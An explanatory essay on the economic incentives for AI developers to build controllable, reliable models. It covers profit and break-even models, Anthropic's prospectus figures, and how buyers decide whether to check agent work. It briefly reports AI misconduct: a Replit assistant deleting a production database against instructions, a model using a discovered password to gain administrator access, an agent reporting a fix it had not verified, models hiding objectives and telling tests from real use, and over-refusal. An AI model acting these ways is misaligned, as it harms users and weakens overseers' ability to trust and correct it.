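# Economic incentives to build AI that is useful enough to pay for itself and controllable enough to trust

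## The developer's problem and the terms needed to follow it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train advanced AI models at very large cost and sell access to them. These companies are usually called developers, and the businesses that build services on the models or use them in their own work are called deployers. A developer recovers its costs only if people will pay for the work its models do, and for much of that work they will pay only if they can trust the model to follow instructions. This gives developers a commercial incentive to make AI controllable as well as capable, though the incentive is strong for some dangers and weak for others.

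An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps on its own, using tools such as a browser. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of tests for agents, includes a small version of a company's invoice processing. The agent receives six supplier invoices, compares each line with the purchase order and the record of goods received, lists every discrepancy, and posts only the invoices that match in full. In one variant, a correction to a delivery record arrives partway through because some units were faulty, and an invoice that would have matched no longer does. In another, the accounting system returns "submitted" after the first posting, and the agent has to check the ledger to find out what happened.

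A company could make this agent very cautious by having it ask a clerk before each step. But to answer, the clerk would need to open the invoice, the order and the delivery record, which is the work the company wanted to hand over. An agent that declined every slightly odd invoice would save about as little work. An agent with no restrictions might occasionally pay the wrong account, and few finance departments would keep using it after the second mistaken payment.

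Only some current models handle money well enough to make such a product plausible. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave twelve models small budgets and 80 purchasing tasks with simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. The three best models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, each failed only one task. But when a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the twelve models together paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of the requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same developer, paid all nine. That difference is hard to attribute to chance, even though each model had only one try at each task. However, the sums were a few cents, and the company behind the test has a stake in the subject because it runs a gateway for reaching AI models.

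### Usefulness, controllability and reliability

*Usefulness* is the value of the work a system does for its user, before subtracting the costs of running the system and checking its output. The checking cost is the cost of having a person or another system find out whether the output is right. *Controllability* is how far the system follows its instructions, stays within the authority its user gave it, and allows people to correct or stop it. *Reliability* is how often the system completes a task correctly, and how consistently it does so when it repeats the task.

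Consistency belongs in that last definition because predictable failures are easier to work around. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured it by running each task several times, taking the share of successes p, and averaging (2p − 1)² over all the tasks. A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task it passes half the time scores 0. Two invoice agents could both be right 90% of the time but differ in consistency. One fails on every foreign-currency invoice, a tenth of the total, and gets everything else right, so its consistency is 1. The other has a 10% chance of getting any invoice wrong, so p is 0.9 for every task and its consistency is 0.64. The company can send foreign-currency invoices to a clerk and let the first agent handle the rest unchecked, but it has to check all of the second agent's work.

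Rabanser and colleagues also conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant, because a person approves its work, but unacceptable when it works on its own. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Their composite reliability score includes robustness to rephrased instructions and awareness of likely failure. The newest models they tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Developers have since released stronger ones, so the gap may have changed.

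Usefulness, controllability and reliability often rise together. An agent that obeys the rule "post only invoices that match in full" is easier to control and also keeps better accounts. But they can come apart in several ways:

- **Consistent and useless.** In *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking work, four models each made eight attempts at dividing a payout among partners. The Opus and Sol models succeeded every time, Grok once and Gemini never. Gemini's record on that task was perfectly consistent.
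- **Capable and disobedient.** Among the incidents that Rabanser and colleagues cite, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.
- **Successful by overstepping.** Anthropic has disclosed, as Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported, that during a cybersecurity evaluation one of its models used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access to a real outside system. The company found no evidence that the model wanted anything beyond its assigned task. An invoice agent that borrowed a manager's login to get a payment out on time would have the same fault.
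- **Controlled and less useful.** OpenAI warned customers that the safeguards on its Astra model might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop their work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Over-refusal is the name for the related fault of declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Anthropic, in the same weeks, was advertising 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions.

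### The developer's profit

In words, a developer's yearly profit is its revenue, minus the cost of training models, minus the cost of running them, minus the cost of safety work, minus whatever part of the expected cost of failures comes back to the developer. In symbols:

**Π = R − T − I − S − (aE + bC)**

R is revenue and T is the cost of training. I is inference cost, the cost of running a trained model to answer requests. S is spending on safety work such as testing, monitoring and training a model to stay within bounds. E is the expected yearly harm from everyday errors, whoever suffers it, and C is the expected yearly harm from catastrophes. The shares of E and C that the developer bears through refunds, lost customers, damages or fines are a and b, each between 0 and 1. Customers lost because of a particular failure count in aE, while people who never sign up because they lack trust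 lower R.

A developer that cares only about profit will pay for a piece of safety work if it costs less than the revenue it adds plus the reduction in aE + bC. The rest of E and C doesn't affect the decision, even if nobody at the company is callous, because those losses never appear in its accounts.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) sets up a similar calculation, with one profit equation for the developer and one for each deployer. The developer's profit is access fees minus inference costs minus safety investment. It has no term for failures, which amounts to setting a to zero in the notation above. The paper assigns the cost of accidents to deployers because a developer does not fully control how they further train and deploy its model, and it considers a liable developer only in an extension. The developer still gains from safety because deployers will pay more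 for access to a model that causes them fewer accidents.

The forces that shape a developer's choices act on different terms of the equation.

| Force | Terms it acts on |
|---|---|
| Cost of building and running models | T and I, and so the R a developer needs to break even |
| The buyer's decision to hand over a task | R |
| Restrictions and safety work, including the "alignment tax" of money, time or performance lost to safety | S, and R where a restriction blocks paid work |
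| Loss of trust after failures | R and a |
| The split of costs between developers and deployers | S and a |
| Liability law | a and b |
| Outside assessment and insurance | R, where buyers can see the results; a and b, where premiums reflect risk |
| Competition between developers | R, and through it the time and money left for S |

Revenue is the least certain of these terms, even for capable models. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% of which reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%.

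The equation simplifies by leaving out every motive except profit. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) made the same simplification in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They called it a kind of worst case, because people who work at AI companies care what their products do, and such motives mostly push towards safety. They also warned that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can help make them so. Some developers have written other aims into their legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). It is unclear how much weight these other aims will carry. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come if and when the public benefit becomes costly (Ortutay, *Anthropic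 promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

### Why companies make safe products at all

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, started from what economists say about ordinary goods. Companies have three reasons to make these goods safe. First, customers pay less for a product they know is dangerous, or buy something else, and a failure damages the maker's reputation. Second, liability law lets injured people sue. Third, regulators set requirements and punish companies that ignore them. Askell and colleagues argued that all three reasons also apply to AI developers, but less strongly.

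Customers are the weakest source of pressure for safety when they cannot judge what they are buying. An airline passenger cannot inspect the plane's software, and a business buying an AI model is in much the same position. The business can wait to see which models fail, but that is a poor plan when a failure might be irreversible. Developers may also be unable to measure the risk in their own systems, in which case an overconfident company will, in good faith, spend too little on safety.

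Liability also fails when harms are too diffuse to pin on one company, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, or when they exceed what any company or insurer could pay. Regulators need to understand the technology in detail, and they face companies that can move abroad and systems that act faster than officials can respond. Askell and colleagues added a more speculative worry that if one developer suddenly got years ahead, its advantage might be worth so much that customer complaints and lawsuits after the fact would hardly matter to it.

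Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues attributed this to regulation, liability and market pressure, which already make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. On that account, societies built the incentives in mature industries, and AI developers could face them too.

Buyers now have tests such as *Agent Money Benchmark*, so they know more about everyday errors than Askell and colleagues expected in 2019. Information about severe risks has not improved in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss dangerous capabilities before release. It also found that developers keep much of what they know to themselves. A few jurisdictions have begun to require safety practices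 by law, but most such practices remain voluntary.

Even a perfectly informed customer has little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a brake fault that could lengthen their stopping distance. The owner of such a car chose it and could have paid more for better brakes, but a pedestrian in front of it had no part in the sale. Economists call the pedestrian's risk an externality, meaning a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is not reflected in the price. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing such harms because the benefit goes to other people.

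### Everyday errors and catastrophic harm

The invoice agent's typical failures are small and frequent, and they affect the customer who pays for it. The customer finds a duplicate payment when reconciling the bank statement, complains, and switches to another model if it keeps happening. So a is fairly high. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's agents misdirect 20,000 payments a year at an average loss of $500. Then E is $10 million. If 60% of that comes back to the developer, aE is $6 million. A $2 million programme that halves the errors would save the developer $3 million, so the developer will fund it without prompting from a regulator.

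This works only for errors that customers notice. In *Bank-World*, a model could distribute the right total but give individual partners the wrong amounts, so checking the total would miss the error. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office software tasks, an agent noticed that it had entered the wrong date on a bill, tried to fix it, and reported the intended date without checking the bill again. Harms to outsiders are also frequent. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI systems that help people make intimate images of others without their consent, where the user has no complaint and the victim was never a customer.

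The calculation changes when the damage could exceed what the developer is worth. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident or misuse that does $1 trillion of damage. C is then $1 billion a year. A developer worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so b is at most a tenth and bC at most $100 million. A $200 million programme that halved the risk would reduce expected harm by $500 million a year but save the developer at most $50 million, so a developer that considered only profit would reject it. Insurance may not cover the rest of the damage. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic told prospective shareholders that even the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

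Rabanser and colleagues keep severe failures out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide them. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would look excellent on average, and a customer who saw only the 99% would have no reason to leave.

The share b is still above zero, because a disaster would hurt a developer's own customers and staff, and the survivors would probably regulate what remained of the industry. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's listed risks include a serious incident involving any company's frontier model, which could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that damage Anthropic too. This risk gives a developer a financial interest in how careful its rivals are. It is a weaker incentive for the developer to spend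 on its own safety work, because a rival's disaster would hurt it however much it had spent.

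## What a frontier model costs and what it must earn

How much a developer can spend on safety depends partly on what it has left after paying for computers. Most developers keep their accounts private, but Anthropic had to disclose its own in October 2026, when it filed a prospectus, the document US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. The prospectus and its November amendment show in unusual detail the finances of a company that trains frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

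### Four kinds of cost

A developer pays for research and training before it sells anything. This spending covers salaries, failed experiments and months of rented chips, and it does not depend on how many customers the finished model attracts. Running the model to answer requests, called inference, costs a little each time, so its total cost grows with sales. Research, training and inference all need computing capacity, or compute. Data centres take years to build, so developers sign long contracts for compute well before they know how much they will need.

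Serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). That was about 15% of its $16.3 billion in revenue. Research and training cost much more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts total computing expense for those six months at $8.945 billion. Even if all $2.4 billion went to computing, about $6.5 billion remains for research, training and other internal work. Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone, but that exceeds the total, so it probably includes salaries and other research spending.

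Safety testing and safeguards are the fourth cost, and there seems to be no public figure for them, partly because they are hard to separate from other spending. A team that tests a model before release is a fixed cost, while a filter that checks every request adds to the cost of inference. Training a model to stay within its instructions uses the same chips and researchers as training it to write code. Outsiders and shareholders therefore cannot easily tell whether a developer has raised or cut its safety spending.

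### What Anthropic earns and what it owes

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times its revenue a year earlier. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the new figures from the amended filing.

| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
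| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin leaves out pay in shares and the cost of matching employees' donations to charity, which came to $2.0 billion in the third quarter. The other main reason for the loss was $5.0 billion of compute that Anthropic rented on short contracts. The company said such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Lower prices and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million.

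*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the October version of the filing, put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, the adjusted margin at 11% and compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The amendment raised all three figures, bringing compute commitments to $895.4 billion.

Anthropic also takes in more cash than it spends. In the first half of 2026 its operations brought in $3.93 billion, and about $3.45 billion remained after it bought equipment, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). It reported a loss of about $80 billion for the same months, but nearly all of that was a non-cash charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares. Anthropic was earning less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute at the end of 2025, and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026.

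Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Spread evenly over twenty years, that would be about $45 billion a year, or two thirds of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic owes at least $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as they deliver it, as Sean (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

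Anthropic's customers have promised far less in return. About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn found that, at the end of June, signed contracts guaranteed only about $10.8 billion of future sales. Anthropic now offers cheaper rates to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years. So far customers have stayed and bought more, and those who were already paying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much.

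### OpenAI and Google

In 2025, the last full year with published figures, OpenAI took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion, or $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. The figures come from audited accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter by capefearadvisors. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. Anthropic spent about $1.04 per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, but comparing that with OpenAI's 2025 figure makes Anthropic look better than it should, because Anthropic's sales were much lower relative to its compute spending in late 2025.

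Google is harder to compare because it can pay for models out of its advertising business. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions a plan to raise $80 billion for Google's AI buildout, but that money is for infrastructure, so the figure is little help in estimating the cost of any one model. Google is also one of Anthropic's largest suppliers, so it earns money when its rival succeeds.

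*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in industry-wide spending on AI over five years. Developers will have to make a profit on that spending, and Mills argues that to do so they must stay ahead of competitors.

### A break-even example

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer spends $7.2 billion on research, training and testing for one model. It charges $1 for each task the model completes, and inference costs 20 cents, so every task contributes 80 cents towards the fixed cost. After twelve months a better model takes the customers. The number of tasks the developer must sell each month to break even is

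**q = F / (m × L)**

where F is the fixed cost, m is the margin per task and L is the number of months on sale. Here q is 7.2 billion / (0.80 × 12), or 750 million tasks a month.

Suppose the release slips by three months. The effect depends on whether the late model also goes out of date three months later. If a rival's release determines when customers leave, the delay shortens the selling period by three months. The developer may also be paying, say, $240 million a month for computers it reserved for the launch.

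| Case | Fixed cost | Margin per task | Months on sale | Tasks needed per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | $7.20 billion | $0.80 | 12 | 750 million |
| Three months late, full selling period, idle computers | $7.92 billion | $0.80 | 12 | 825 million |
| Three months late, shorter selling period | $7.20 billion | $0.80 | 9 | 1,000 million |
| Three months late, shorter selling period, idle computers | $7.92 billion | $0.80 | 9 | 1,100 million |
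| On time, price cut to 80 cents | $7.20 billion | $0.60 | 12 | 1,000 million |

A three-month delay can therefore raise the sales target by 10% or by 47%, depending almost entirely on how fast rivals move. A developer that released on time but had to cut its price by a fifth would need the same monthly sales as one that lost a quarter of its selling period.

The twelve-month life is an assumption, and real models don't stop selling on a fixed date. But some evidence suggests that a developer's position relative to its rivals affects its sales. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter mainly to a period when its models compared poorly with those of OpenAI and others, though he notes that some people attribute it to seasonal effects.

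A delay can also pay for itself if it improves the model enough for the developer to charge more. In the costliest case above, if sales stay at 750 million tasks a month for nine months, the developer breaks even by charging $1.37 per task instead of $1. A clerk on $25 an hour costs about 42 cents a minute, so a business would pay the extra 37 cents for a more reliable invoice agent if it saved the clerk a minute of checking per invoice. But if the developer spent the three months making a rare catastrophe less likely, the clerk would save no time, and the developer would have to find the money elsewhere.

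### Why commitments make waiting expensive

Anthropic spent about $1.7 billion a month on short-term compute alone in the third quarter, far more than the $240 million a month in the example. A developer that postpones a release can use some of its computers for research or older models, so only the capacity it cannot reuse counts as a cost of waiting. The share it cannot reuse grows as more capacity arrives under contracts the developer cannot cancel.

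Some of Anthropic's financing also becomes more expensive over time. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes $42 billion of notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent. The interest compounds instead of falling due in cash, and at 9% a debt doubles in about eight years if the borrower repays nothing. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so Anthropic could lose some of that money if sales are weak.

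Anthropic could still hold a model back for three months without collapsing. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover about eight quarters of expenses at the latest rate with no sales. The share sale in November then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But the new shareholders paid for growth, and the company would find it hard to explain a year of flat sales to them. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) puts the company's value at the IPO price at about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its yearly revenue at the third-quarter pace.

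The need for growth also affects what developers build. If the developer of the $7.2 billion model sells it as an assistant for $25 a month and keeps $20 after inference costs, it needs 30 million subscribers for a year to break even. People compare the price of an assistant with that of other software, but a business might pay $2,500 a month for the same model if it can do most of a clerk's job, because an employer compares the price with a salary. At the same margin, the developer would need only 300,000 such customers.

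This gives developers a strong reason to build agents that finish whole jobs, with mixed effects on safety. A business won't hand over a whole job to a system that ignores instructions, so the developer has to make the agent controllable enough to sell. But the agent also needs access to accounts, email and company records, and it works unsupervised for longer, so any failure the developer misses can do more damage.

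### Automating the developer's own research

The most valuable job an AI developer could automate may be building AI. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* calls the end point "closing the loop", when agents could build and train new models themselves and each version of Claude could improve the next. The essay describes this as neither achieved nor inevitable. By November the company was telling investors that it might "imminently" meet its own threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. Rijo explains that meeting this threshold would trigger extra safety rules.

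Automated research could lower the fixed cost, F, in the break-even formula, because each improvement would take fewer people and less time. But it could also shorten the selling period, L. If every leading developer improves its models twice as fast, each model might sell for six months instead of twelve. The developer in the example would then need 1.5 billion tasks a month to break even, unless its fixed cost also fell by half. A developer that kept to the old pace would face the shorter selling period without the savings, so even a company that would prefer a slower industry has a strong financial reason to automate.

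When a developer uses its own model to write code, the model's mistakes harm its own work, so it has good reason to correct the errors it finds. The errors it can't find are more worrying. Anthropic told investors that its models now perform a growing share of its research, including safety research. It warned, in risk factors quoted by Nolan, that misaligned behaviour inside the company could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models". Anthropic added that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned may decline as a result. A profit-seeking developer would normally respond by checking more, but that would use up some of the time it automated the research to save.

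### Why build something dangerous?

Anthropic told prospective shareholders that people inside and outside the company worry that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies rarely write this about their own product while asking the public to invest in them. Developers who share the worry usually defend their work by citing its expected benefits or arguing that somebody else would build the technology anyway.

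According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that if people manage AI well, it could make major diseases curable, speed up science and economic growth, and "solve problems that have resisted generations of human effort". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "an age of miracles" in the video for investors.

The main objection is that the people who benefit may not be the people who are harmed. Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, makes this argument in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), complaining that the prospectus counts harms only where they might become a cost to Anthropic. With Oxfam he has compiled a register of 103 AI risks, which includes the cases of people whom a Dutch fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and Kenyan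 workers who had the traumatic job of labelling toxic content. Most of the people affected, he says, never agreed to bear the harm and got little in return. The cases involve several companies and some much simpler systems, so they are weak evidence about what frontier models will do. But the objection doesn't depend on them, because even a very large total benefit wouldn't settle who had the right to accept the risk for everyone else.

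The argument that others would build frontier models anyway rests on the difficulty of stopping alone. In *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 龙 quotes Anthropic's argument from its June essay that developers can hide a training run more easily than a government can hide a missile silo, and that whoever keeps going while the rest pause may take the lead. Anthropic said the world would benefit from having the option to slow down or pause. But by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company will take few steps toward that unless the rest of the industry does too, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

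Every developer can use this reasoning, so if each one builds because the others will, all of them build, and each company's work becomes the next company's evidence that stopping is pointless. The reasoning justifies a careful developer only if that developer replaces a careless one. A careful developer that just adds to the competition may speed everyone up. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, rejects the argument more directly. He told Mills that he does not believe anyone can scale AI safely, and that leading companies should stop putting their vast computing power into better models. Akshay Krishnaswamy of the software company Palantir told Mills that people can work out how to do it safely. Nobody has settled this technical question, and developers have a financial interest in Krishnaswamy's answer.

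龙 reports that some critics also suspect Anthropic of talking up AI's dangers to get its competitors regulated, or to keep its lead by persuading everyone else to stop. These suspicions are hard to test because the company could have published the same essay whether or not it was sincere.

### Profit and the mission

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic can legally choose a course that earns less. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally appoint and remove a majority of the board. On most other matters the founders together hold 50.1% of the votes, according to the cover of its prospectus, so outside shareholders cannot easily force a change of direction.

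Anthropic has already given up some money. It lost US government business because it refused to drop certain limits on military use. It has also pledged at least 5% of its stock, worth about $75 billion at the price of the share sale, to a public benefit fund. But a company can give away stock without changing how it trains a model or when it releases one.

Critics say these arrangements don't commit Anthropic to any particular sacrifice. Experts told Ortutay that the arrangements leave the company largely free to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Chakravorti adds that its reports on that benefit have so far described effort rather than results. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. The founders and employees together can overrule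 the trust.

The critics are right that the company has promised no particular sacrifice, but its legal form still has some value. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Twitter. Elon Musk offered far more for the company than its directors' advisers thought it was worth. Gadinis said that even if the directors had considered Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, their duty to shareholders would have obliged them to sell. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse such an offer, and Anthropic's could use that freedom to hold back a profitable model.

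## How a buyer decides whether to hand over a task

A developer earns its revenue when people and businesses give work to its model instead of to a person. Few buyers make this decision by calculation, but writing it out as one shows how much a more reliable model is worth to them and when they can stop paying someone to check the work.

### Checked and unchecked work

Consider a task that costs a business $200 when a person does it, and suppose a correct result is worth exactly that much.

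| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Value of a correct result, here equal to the cost of having a person do the task | $200 |
| p | Chance that the AI gets the task right | varies |
| c | Inference cost, as the buyer pays it | $5 |
| k | Checking cost | $40 |
| d | Share of errors that checking catches | 0.9 |
| L | Loss from an error that nobody catches | $5,000 |

The figures are invented, but $5 is a realistic price for a fairly long task. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the price of Claude Fable 5.2 as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A token is a word or part of one. At those rates, $5 pays for 375,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens.

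If nobody checks the result, the business gains v when the AI is right, loses L when it is wrong, and pays c either way:

**Unchecked value = pv − (1 − p)L − c**

If somebody does check, a person redoes every task on which the check finds an error. The redone task costs $200 and is worth $200, so it nets zero. Only the errors that slip through cause a loss, but the business now pays for checking every time:

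**Checked value = pv − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c − k**

At p = 0.95, unchecked use loses $65 per task (190 − 250 − 5), while checked use gains $120 (190 − 25 − 5 − 40).

| Chance of a correct result | Unchecked value | Checked value |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | −$1,105 | −$20 |
| 90% | −$325 | $85 |
| 95% | −$65 | $120 |
| 97% | $39 | $134 |
| 99% | $143 | $148 |
| 99.9% | $190 | $154 |

With these numbers, checked use breaks even at about 78% reliability and unchecked use at about 96.3%. At 96.3%, checked use is still worth about $130 a task, so the buyer should keep checking. Checking is worthwhile as long as it prevents more loss than it costs, or (1 − p)dL > k, which holds until p reaches 1 − k/(dL), about 99.1%.

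### What extra reliability is worth

While the buyer checks everything, an extra percentage point of reliability is worth $7 a task, because the checker would have caught most of those errors anyway. Once the buyer stops checking, each further point is worth $52. Improving a model from 90% to 95% reliability therefore adds $35 to the value of the buyer's better option, whether that is checking or not checking. Improving it from 99% to 99.9% adds about $42, mostly because the buyer no longer pays a checker.

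The buyer's gain also limits what a developer can charge. A buyer would pay up to $125 per task for the 95% model and up to about $195 for the 99.9% model, if nobody offered the same thing for less. The difference gives developers a strong commercial reason to make agents reliable.

The example holds d fixed, which may be too generous. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, calls the model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer (Mollick, 2026). But he finds that the weaknesses of the newest models are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, and so are harder to describe. Errors that are hard to describe are probably hard to catch. If a model is right 97% of the time but a checker finds only half of its errors, checked use is worth $74 a task, less than the $120 from a model that is right 95% of the time and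 makes mistakes that are easy to see.

A buyer can save money by checking only the tasks the agent flags as uncertain. Suppose the agent flags a tenth of its tasks, and those contain four fifths of its errors. At 95% reliability, checking only the flagged tasks is worth $111 to the buyer, slightly less than the $120 from checking everything. It is worth more than checking everything at 97% ($143 against $134) and at 99% ($175 against $148). The agent can also decline uncertain tasks. A refusal takes a little time and costs the buyer $5, far less than an uncaught error, but an agent that refuses too often doesn't save the buyer any work.

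Selective checking depends on whether the agent can flag the answers that are likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish calibration from discrimination. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on, say, 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. An agent discriminates well if it reports higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on the ones it gets wrong. An agent that is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the buyer choose what to check. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has improved on simulated customer service but not on a broader set of assistant tasks, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.

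L is also an average, and a few very bad errors can account for most of it. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. A hundred errors that cost $5,000 on average might be 99 that cost $500 each and one that costs about $450,000. A buyer who ran a short trial would probably see only $500 errors and estimate L at a tenth of its true value.

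### Longer tasks give errors more chances

Agents work in steps, and a mistake at any step can spoil the result. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of completing a 50-step task. The buyer in the example could stop checking if that chance were 99.1%, which would require the agent to get each step right about 99.98% of the time, or make one mistake in roughly 5,600 steps.

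Real agents do better than this when they correct their own mistakes. If the agent corrected four out of five, its success rate over 50 steps would rise from 61% to 90%. Mistakes also cluster, because some tasks are much harder than others. A developer can make long tasks more reliable by training agents to recover from errors, without making each step perfect.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the fall in success as tasks get longer. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.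 A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the work is, not how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | – |

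The GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the Opus 4.6 figure comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The working-week figure presumably assumes a 50% success rate, the level METR usually gives first.

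Most buyers need a model to succeed more than half the time, and the 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% one. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original figures for GPT-5, from before METR enlarged its set of tasks, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Extending the same curve to 99%, close to the reliability at which the buyer in the example stops checking, gives about half a minute. Even if that figure had grown as fast as the 50% horizon has since then, it would be under ten minutes. This is a rough extrapolation from one older model. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result, but it expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend.

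An average success rate can also make a model look less useful than it is. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. As with the foreign-currency invoices, a buyer who can identify the tasks the model always gets right can hand those over unchecked.

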